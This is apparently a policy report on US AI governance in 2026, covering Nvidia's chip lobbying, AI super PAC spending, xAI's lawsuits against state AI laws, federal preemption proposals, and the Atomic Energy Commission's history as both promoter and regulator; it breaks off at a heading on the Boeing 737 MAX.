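Nvidia's campaign to sell its H200 chips in China shows what direct access to a president may achieve. The H200 is an older but still powerful AI chip that the US government had kept out of China. Chief executive Jensen Huang argued that a ban would push China to build its own chip industry, while sales would keep the country dependent on American technology. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that sales would help China's chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Both men had a financial interest in the policy they supported, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that need them.

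Huang lobbied for months and met President Trump in early December 2025. That month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Under a January rule, the Commerce Department would review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. The rule also required that the US government receive 25 percent of the revenue, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

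Between December and May, suppliers sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China, and Commerce approved more than 879,000. Tencent got permission to buy all 150,000 chips it had requested, but Alibaba got permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it had requested. Tencent had been on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. Alibaba was on the list briefly in February 2026, and the Pentagon restored it in June, after Commerce had approved the sales.

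The public learned these figures on 19 November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that Mast had used his powers under export law to release the records. Olson's reasoning fits this case well because Nvidia knew what it had requested and how much it could earn, while the public could not weigh the security risk without knowing which companies were getting the chips.

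Permission led to few sales at first. Customers had received no approved chips by May and few by mid-July, and China's government also restricted some purchases. In the three months to October, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China, more than 1,000 times its quarterly spending on federal lobbying. It halted shipments in November.

Huang's meetings are one plausible cause of the change in policy, among others. The government gained a share of the revenue, some officials already agreed with his argument, and Trump wanted a trade deal with China. Nvidia did not get everything it asked for, since Commerce approved only about a quarter of the chips that suppliers wanted to ship. Its access also did not prevent the November rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies abroad.

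The administration also sought out Nvidia. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump called Huang twice during his brief absence as chief executive, and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A government that considers a company strategic may listen to its chief executive even if its lobbyists achieve little. At a Senate hearing on export controls on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The licensing records show what officials approved, but officials' notes and testimony would be better evidence of why they approved it.

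### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future supports light federal regulation and, in many cases, overriding state AI laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter regulation. Scripps News reported that its group Public First Action had raised $80 million at one point before the election, half of it from Anthropic.

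| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85 percent) | 10 (59 percent) |

The figures come from NDTV Profit, which published them when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. They don't show that Leading the Future had more influence, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. If spending had no effect, a group that backed 48 candidates who each had a 90 percent chance of winning could expect about 43 wins, two more than Leading the Future's total, while a group that backed candidates in 17 evenly matched races could expect eight or nine.

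Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how many candidates would have won without it. Researchers could compare candidates in close races who received help with similar candidates who did not. Even that would be difficult, because donors look for candidates who are likely to win anyway.

The best-known race was the June Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress. Think Big, which gets most of its money from Leading the Future, spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. Leading the Future can say that it helped defeat a prominent regulator, but money alone does not explain the result, since Public First spent almost twice as much as Think Big.

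The defeat could still discourage other legislators from writing such bills, and a single threat may be enough to do the same. Counting wins would not measure this kind of influence. In 2023, Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm announced that it would support like-minded candidates. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials understood this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

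But Bores's defeat also mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. In November, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that an allied group spent $4.8 million to help Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

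Politicians don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Other winners may support the group's agenda because they already agreed with it, and donors often choose candidates for that reason.

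Leading the Future also has an easier task than Public First. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Congress. Supporters of regulation therefore need votes from at least four Republicans even if every Democrat agrees, while opponents need only 41 senators to block a vote.

### When companies ask for regulation

Some AI companies that spend money in Washington also ask for regulation. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Three days later, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

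One explanation is that these companies fear what they are building. Like a country in an AI race, a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival, so it has reason to want a rule that binds everyone.

A less flattering explanation, based on Stigler's theory, is that a large company may gain from a rule that raises everyone's costs, because it can afford lawyers, evaluators and audits more easily than a small one. An agreement on the pace of development could also protect the companies that are already ahead.

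This explanation does not fit the state laws well. The heavier duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large developers, so small companies avoid most of the cost. Only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews covered using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, nevertheless says technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

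A more likely selfish motive is to turn a company's existing practices into law. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models loses little from a law requiring both, while a rival that does neither has to catch up. The rival could be as large as Meta, so an exemption for small companies would not rule out this motive. The public might still benefit if the practices are good.

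The call to slow down AI development is harder to judge. An agreement between competitors to limit development could break US antitrust law, and OpenAI has lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Companies would need such protection whether they sincerely wanted to coordinate on safety or wanted to divide up a market.

The companies' past conduct suggests what they want. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, even though the bill did not require a licence. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future also conflict with OpenAI's call for regulation, though he gave the money personally. Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047 before giving it cautious support. It then endorsed SB 53 and gave about $40 million to Public First Action, roughly seven times what it spent on federal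 lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. That is strong evidence that Anthropic wants regulation, but it does not show whether its motive is safety or a competitive advantage.

A better test would be whether a company supports a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, such as an audit of a model it is about to release while competitors have nothing ready. It would also help to know whether the company keeps its commitments when a competitor refuses to match them, and whether it asks for the same things in private as in public. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private. Congress could make private lobbying easier to check by requiring companies to disclose their position on each bill, and any wording they proposed, in their lobbying filings.

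## Lawsuits and the dispute over who may regulate

A company that fails to stop a law in the legislature can challenge it in court. Elon Musk's xAI has sued over AI laws in California, Colorado and Minnesota, and the Justice Department took its side in Colorado and Minnesota. The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws more broadly, although Congress has passed no frontier-model safety rules to replace them. None of the three laws deals with catastrophic risk, but the cases give some idea of what would happen to a law that does.

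### How a lawsuit delays a rule

A company challenging a law must first show standing: that the law harms it or soon will, and that a court could remedy the harm. A developer that faces compliance costs or a credible threat of fines usually has standing even before anyone enforces the law. Even so, Minnesota disputed xAI's standing to challenge the state's ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic nudity to pictures of people, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

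A constitutional case can take years, so a company challenging an AI law normally asks early for a preliminary injunction. Under the test in the Supreme Court's *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Courts usually treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable, but they are less consistent about compliance costs. Companies therefore have a reason to describe an AI law as a restriction on speech.

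Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a law costs a developer $2 million a month and that a lawsuit has a 30 percent chance of producing an injunction that lasts 12 months. The expected saving is

0.3 × 12 × $2 million = $7.2 million

so it pays to sue if the legal costs are lower than that. If they are $3 million, a 12.5 percent chance of an injunction is enough. A company can therefore have a good financial reason to bring a case it expects to lose.

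The real saving may be smaller, because an injunction only postpones one-off costs such as building a testing system. But winning could discourage other US states from passing similar laws, which may be worth more to a developer than avoiding a year of compliance costs. A developer may sue even over a cheap rule, although the calculation suggests this should be rare, since at $100,000 a month the expected saving is only $360,000. xAI, for example, sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their summaries without going to court. xAI said the law would expose trade secrets, which may have worried it more than the cost of writing a summary.

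xAI has not yet won a contested injunction. In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013. According to Reason's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim but found that the company had not shown this was likely.

xAI asked for an emergency order against Minnesota's nudification ban three days before it took effect and almost three months after the governor signed it. The judge refused, taking the wait as a sign that the harm was not urgent. The Justice Department then filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), but in September the judge also refused a preliminary injunction. He again relied mainly on the delay and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block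 Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance between the two sides favoured Minnesota.

A stronger case can succeed quickly. Another federal judge suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued.

Appeals tend to prolong the effect of the first judge's decision. xAI appealed in both cases, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the AB 2013 case on 18 November, more than eight months after Bernal's ruling. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's argument. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 stayed in force throughout, but if Bernal had suspended it, it might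 have stayed suspended for just as long.

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court largely ended federal injunctions that cover people outside a lawsuit, so an injunction may protect only the company that asked for it. A developer that wins an injunction can avoid costs its competitors still have to pay, which gives them a reason to sue as well.

Lawsuits can also make other legislatures more cautious, because a US state that loses a constitutional case may have to pay the company's legal fees as well as its own. This effect is hard to measure, since nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. Connecticut did pass an AI bill on 1 May 2026, a week after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), and Minnesota enacted its nudification ban at about the same time. But lawsuits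 may still deter safety laws, because legislators can defend a ban on fake nude images more easily than a rule that might hold back a frontier model.

### The Colorado case

Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. The law covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and the businesses also had to assess each system's impact every year. Violations could cost up to $20,000 each, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). The law did not address catastrophic risk, so releasing a model that was good at cyberattacks would not have violated it.

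The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators could not agree on how to amend it and in August 2025, long before xAI sued, they postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 17 March 2026 a working group set up by the governor proposed a much narrower law that would start in January 2027.

xAI sued on 9 April. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 order on the subject. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) quotes the department's claim that success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. A law about discrimination in hiring and lending has little obvious connection with that race.

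On 27 April, 18 days after xAI sued, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a deal between the company and Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. Weiser would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI had until 28 days after Colorado finished writing rules under the law, or under any replacement, to file that request. The deal gave xAI the main benefit of an injunction without requiring it to persuade a judge to grant one.

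Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the delay, though some accounts say that the court blocked the law. Lawyers' accounts of Weiser's promise also differ. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* says he promised not to enforce the law against xAI. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes a broader promise not to enforce it at all for the time being, in which case xAI's competitors got the same relief without suing.

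Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*, the new law repealed the old framework and replaced the broad duty to assess systems with narrower, notice-based requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

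The lawsuit was probably not the main cause of the delay. Colorado had already postponed the law by five months, and the working group had proposed the narrower scope and the January date three weeks before xAI sued. But legislators had failed to agree on changes in two regular sessions and a special one, and they passed this bill in less than two weeks. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's support for it may have helped them agree by raising the risk that a court would block the old law. No judge decided whether xAI was right, because the legislature acted first.

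### The main legal arguments against AI laws

xAI's free speech argument was that Colorado would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's views on fairness. It relied partly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. Colorado's best reply would have been that a score used to reject a job applicant is part of a hiring decision, and governments have regulated discrimination in hiring for decades.

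The AB 2013 case is more relevant to frontier models because the safety laws covering them also rely heavily on disclosure. Bernal treated the training data summaries as commercial speech, since they help customers choose between products. California therefore has to show that its law directly advances a substantial public interest and requires no more than necessary. Bernal doubted that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but he left open whether a full trial might show that the law requires too much.

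A developer that challenged a safety law such as California's SB 53 might compare its safety framework to the content moderation reports that California once required from social media companies. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found parts of that requirement probably unconstitutional because they made companies give their views on controversial subjects such as hate speech. California could reply that test results and security measures are facts about a product. This argument has a reasonable chance of succeeding, because the judges who heard the AB 2013 appeal cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. A federal law that replaced the state laws would raise the same question, because the First Amendment also applies to Congress.

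xAI also argued that AB 2013 and the Colorado law were too vague. Bernal was not persuaded about AB 2013, partly because xAI claimed not to know what a "dataset" was but used the word with ease throughout its complaint.

The second argument concerns trade between US states. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer that a state may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden them too heavily. As National Law Review recounts, xAI complained that Colorado's law could apply to a system developed anywhere if it affected a single Colorado resident. The company also said that it might have to retrain its model for the whole country, and that this burden would be "clearly excessive" compared with the law's local benefits.

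Colorado could have cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Almost all the pork sold in California came from other states, but the Court did not accept that a law is invalid merely because it changes how people work elsewhere in the US. None of the rulings in xAI's three cases decided this question. The argument that a state is regulating conduct outside its borders may be stronger against a rule about a developer's internal use of a model, such as New York's, because the company may use the model entirely in California and sell nothing in New York that depends on it. New York would answer that a disaster caused by such a model could still hurt New Yorkers.

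The Justice Department based its case on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by US states. It objected that Colorado could hold companies responsible for unequal results shown by "statistics alone". To avoid liability, a developer might adjust its model to favour some groups, which in hiring would mean disfavouring others. The department also challenged an exemption for systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination".

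Colorado could have answered the first complaint by saying that the law required reasonable care, not equal results, and covered only "unlawful" treatment or effects. A developer can often reduce an unfair effect without favouring anyone, for example by removing applicants' postcodes from a hiring model when they are irrelevant to the job. Federal employment law has also allowed claims based on unequal results since 1971. The exemption was more vulnerable, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Advertising a job more widely is easier to defend than choosing an applicant by race, but the exemption could be read to cover both.

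This argument is of little use against frontier safety laws, which don't address race or sex. It may also have been the federal government's easiest way to join the Colorado case. The department used a part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it join private equal protection lawsuits. The department would need a different legal basis to challenge SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

The last argument threatens federal rules more than US state ones. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, rather than defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading. An agency that applies an old law to AI is therefore more likely to lose in court. The decision can also protect state laws, because a judge would not have to accept a federal agency's claim that an existing statute overrides them.

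Defenders of agency power can reply that *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion by statute, as long as the agency stays within the statute's limits. Congress therefore has a reason to grant broad powers over AI expressly. Courts have not yet tested this argument on a binding federal safety rule for frontier models, because no such rule exists.

### Preemption by executive order

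Because federal law is supreme, Congress can override US state laws by statute, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to do this without first agreeing on federal AI rules. They proposed banning states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, then cut the period to five and limited the ban to states seeking federal broadband grants. *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that many senators worried about losing protections for children and copyright. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to keep the ban out of a budget bill. Supporters then tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

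President Trump turned to the courts instead. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging US state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. According to a January memo reported in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the Task Force would argue that such laws interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or were otherwise illegal.

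But a task force cannot cancel a state law. Mondaq explains that the Commerce Department would first have to identify the law, the Justice Department would have to sue, and a court would have to grant an injunction. The federal government used a statute to stop US states from regulating airline prices and routes. The order was meant to achieve something similar through the courts, without a statute.

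Commerce missed its deadline for listing onerous laws, which was 11 March 2026 according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). National Law Review reports that related work at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission was also unfinished in May.

On 1 July the FTC voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In it, the FTC claimed that federal law already displaced a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had repealed the law the FTC used as its example, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

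The litigation achieved little more, since neither the Colorado nor the Minnesota case produced a ruling against a US state law. In October 2026 the attorney general merged the Task Force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters but will also coordinate cases against criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. The administration can still challenge US state laws, but they are no longer the new task force's only target.

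### From a moratorium to a federal minimum

After the failures of 2025, members of Congress began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

| Proposal | US state AI laws it would displace | Federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general, for ten years (later five) | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop models, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits every six months, disclosure before release |
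| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, outside review |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | More incident reporting, plus audits of AI systems that help build new models |

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the Great American AI Act, a draft they later split among House committees. Its duties would have been stricter in some ways than those of US states. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, so a week-long violation could have cost more than twice New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation. The federal testing office, CAISI, would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its current budget. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that the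 audit and transparency duties, like the preemption, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan's office said the draft would override AB 2013 and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that the draft would turn existing state protections into a maximum.

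The July version of the FRONTIER Act barred US states from imposing new duties in certain areas, including auditing. Illinois had the most to lose because its law, SB 315, requires yearly outside audits. Companies could argue that these audits were new duties because they have not begun.

California's SB 813 takes another approach to outside checks. In its 2025 version, state-approved private bodies would certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection could persuade developers to accept more scrutiny, but certifiers that compete for their business have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act would also use private organisations, which Saxena calls independent verification organisations, to review developers. If Congress chose one national system now, it would do so before anyone had compared Illinois' compulsory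 audits with voluntary certification in practice.

The November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, changed what Trahan could ask for. On 19 November she published an outline of the revised bill. It uses "floor preemption", which means it would override weaker US state laws but leave stricter ones in force. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

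A Democratic majority makes it much less likely that Congress will override strong US state laws, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* concludes. It does not guarantee a federal law, because the bill needs some Republican votes to pass the Senate and President Trump can veto it. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. The revision may also make Republican votes harder to get, because companies that accepted federal duties to escape stricter US state laws would now face both. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

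### One national standard

There is a good case for national rules on frontier models. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it throughout the country, so 50 sets of tests could add a lot of work without making the model safer. The strictest large state could also end up setting the rules for people who cannot vote there. The federal government has better access to secret information about cyberattacks and weapons, and it can negotiate with China. Supporters of preemption add that conflicting laws would slow American companies down and help Chinese ones. Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* expected Republicans to use this argument in Congress. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, warned in May that preemption becomes harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws.

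So far, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are so similar that a company can mostly comply with all three by meeting the shortest reporting deadline and undergoing the audits Illinois requires. US states differ more over how businesses may use AI, for example in hiring, but the 2026 bills in Congress would leave most of those differences in place. Supporters of the bills are therefore asking Congress more to prevent a possible future patchwork of frontier safety laws than to remove an existing one.

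The main danger is that US state rules could disappear before federal ones are working. The 2025 moratorium would have left this gap open for years. The Great American AI Act would have narrowed it by putting the main duties in the statute, but the government would still have had to license auditors and build up CAISI. If important details needed a federal rule, and that rule took the four-year average found in the government's 2009 audit, the three years of preemption would end before the rule was ready.

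Congress could avoid this by keeping each US state rule in force until a federal agency can enforce its replacement. Floor preemption goes further and keeps stricter state rules permanently, but it can be hard to decide which rule is stricter. If New York requires faster incident reports and federal law requires more audits, a court could compare the two laws provision by provision or as a whole, and companies would probably sue over that too.

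Some supporters of federal rules do not want them to preempt state laws. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to require safety tests and incident reports but leave US state powers intact, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). One of them was Keith Ellison, whom xAI had sued over Minnesota's nudification ban. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the attorneys general wanted Congress to act immediately. Keeping state laws in the meantime would give companies that want a single standard a reason to help Congress finish one. If Congress preempted state laws first, those companies could save money for as long as the federal rules were delayed.

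## Nuclear power and aviation: promoter and regulator in one agency

If Congress passes a national law on frontier models, it will have to choose an agency to enforce it, and some of the candidates are already responsible for helping the industry. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. The European Union's AI Office supervises the most capable models and also supports European AI companies. An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote an industry and to police its safety. Congress gave dual mandates to its nuclear agency in 1954 and its aviation agency in 1958, and later tried to undo both.

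### How the two duties conflict

Imagine that a test suggests a fault in a reactor that an agency is about to license. The staff put the probability that the fault is real and will cause an accident at *p*. The accident would do damage *D*, and waiting for better tests would cost *K*. Waiting is worthwhile if

*p* > *K*/*D*

If *D* is 1,000 and *K* is 10, the agency should wait whenever *p* is above 1 percent. But an agency that weighs the cost of waiting three times as heavily as the damage will wait only when *p* is above 3 percent. If *p* is 2 percent, it will license the reactor even though the expected damage is twice the cost of waiting.

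Officials can make this mistake in good faith. Safety research and reactor development share a budget, and the legislators who approve it want to see reactors. A finished reactor is easier to show them than a prevented accident. Since *p* is a matter of judgment, officials who want the reactor can settle on a low figure. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes this habit at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), where officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that the reactors would be built.

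An agency responsible only for safety may instead be too cautious, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for power plants that are never built. If it gives the losses from delay a tenth of their proper weight, it will wait whenever *p* is above 0.1 percent, even when those losses far exceed the expected damage.

### The race for civilian reactors

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a virtual monopoly on nuclear technology. Congress opened the field to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, although forecasts showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity. Officials were afraid that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would build a civilian industry first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would move towards the Soviet Union if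 the Soviets won. Congress told the AEC to encourage a commercial industry, protect the public from it and continue making nuclear weapons.

The AEC soon had to choose between the first two. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1, an advanced reactor called a fast breeder, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. That June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking in August, though the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The AEC refused to give the advisers' report to Michigan's governor and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential.

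The commissioners approved a conditional permit in August by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Two of the reactor's fuel assemblies later melted. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a group that favours nuclear power, notes that no radiation escaped and that the reactor had several further layers of protection.

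The dispute led the oversight committee to ask its staff whether Congress should split the AEC. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble hiring qualified people, a problem the EU's AI Office has now. Congress instead made the advisers' reports on licence applications public and required hearings on every reactor.

The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were part of a bill the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover at most $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government covered more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Walker and Wellock call the $500 million figure rather arbitrary. An AEC study that year estimated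 that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, and $560 million would have covered 8 percent of that.

Like a waived safety rule, Price-Anderson was a subsidy that cost the treasury little unless something went wrong. It gave victims a more certain source of compensation than a bankrupt utility, and Congress could vote to pay them more. But the companies no longer had to consider most of the damage a very bad accident might do.

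### What the AEC knew about emergency cooling

In the late 1960s, utilities ordered many reactors several times larger than any in operation. The AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent between 1965 and 1970, but its regulatory staff grew by 50 percent.

The larger reactors also had a new safety problem. In October 1967 an AEC task force reported that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling failed, the melting core might break through the containment building. Protecting the public therefore depended on emergency systems that engineers had barely tested. Since the early 1960s the AEC had been planning an experimental reactor to study such an accident. But it took money from that project and other safety research to develop breeder reactors, despite complaints from its advisers and regulatory staff.

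In late 1970 and early 1971, AEC researchers ran small preliminary tests on an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests cast doubt on the calculations the AEC had relied on to show that emergency cooling would work. They did not prove that it would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

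The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee. At the time, utilities were demanding faster licences, and the AEC was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the agency published interim criteria that limited how hot reactors could run, which forced some plants to reduce their power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called the criteria vague and meaningless. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts.

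Public hearings began in January 1972 and took up 135 days spread across a year and a half. Ford and Kendall (1974) note that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The AEC announced the final rule in December 1973, with small but important changes to the interim criteria.

The final rule therefore came more than six years after the task force's report and almost three years after the tests. But the AEC imposed its interim limits within about six months of the tests, which is faster than most recent AI rules. The interim limits may also have been adequate. In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power further, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The dual mandate did not stop the AEC from regulating, and its effects are clearer in the research the AEC chose not to fund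 and the results it withheld.

### The split of 1974

The AEC was losing public trust for other reasons too. It declined to regulate the hot water that nuclear plants released into rivers, saying it had no legal power to do so. The courts agreed, but the AEC also opposed bills to give it that power unless they imposed the same conditions on coal and oil plants, because it did not want nuclear power to become less competitive. In July 1971 a court ruled that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

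James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, accepted the ruling. In October he told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political and commercial battles. The AEC had therefore begun to behave differently under new leadership three years before Congress restructured it.

President Ford signed the law that split the AEC on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over promotion. Congress had first considered the idea eighteen years earlier. Safety was only one reason for the split. Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research programmes together.

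In March 1979 a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission found that the NRC still put licensing ahead of safety and that some of "the old AEC promotional philosophy" survived in key offices. One likely reason is that many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC.

### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

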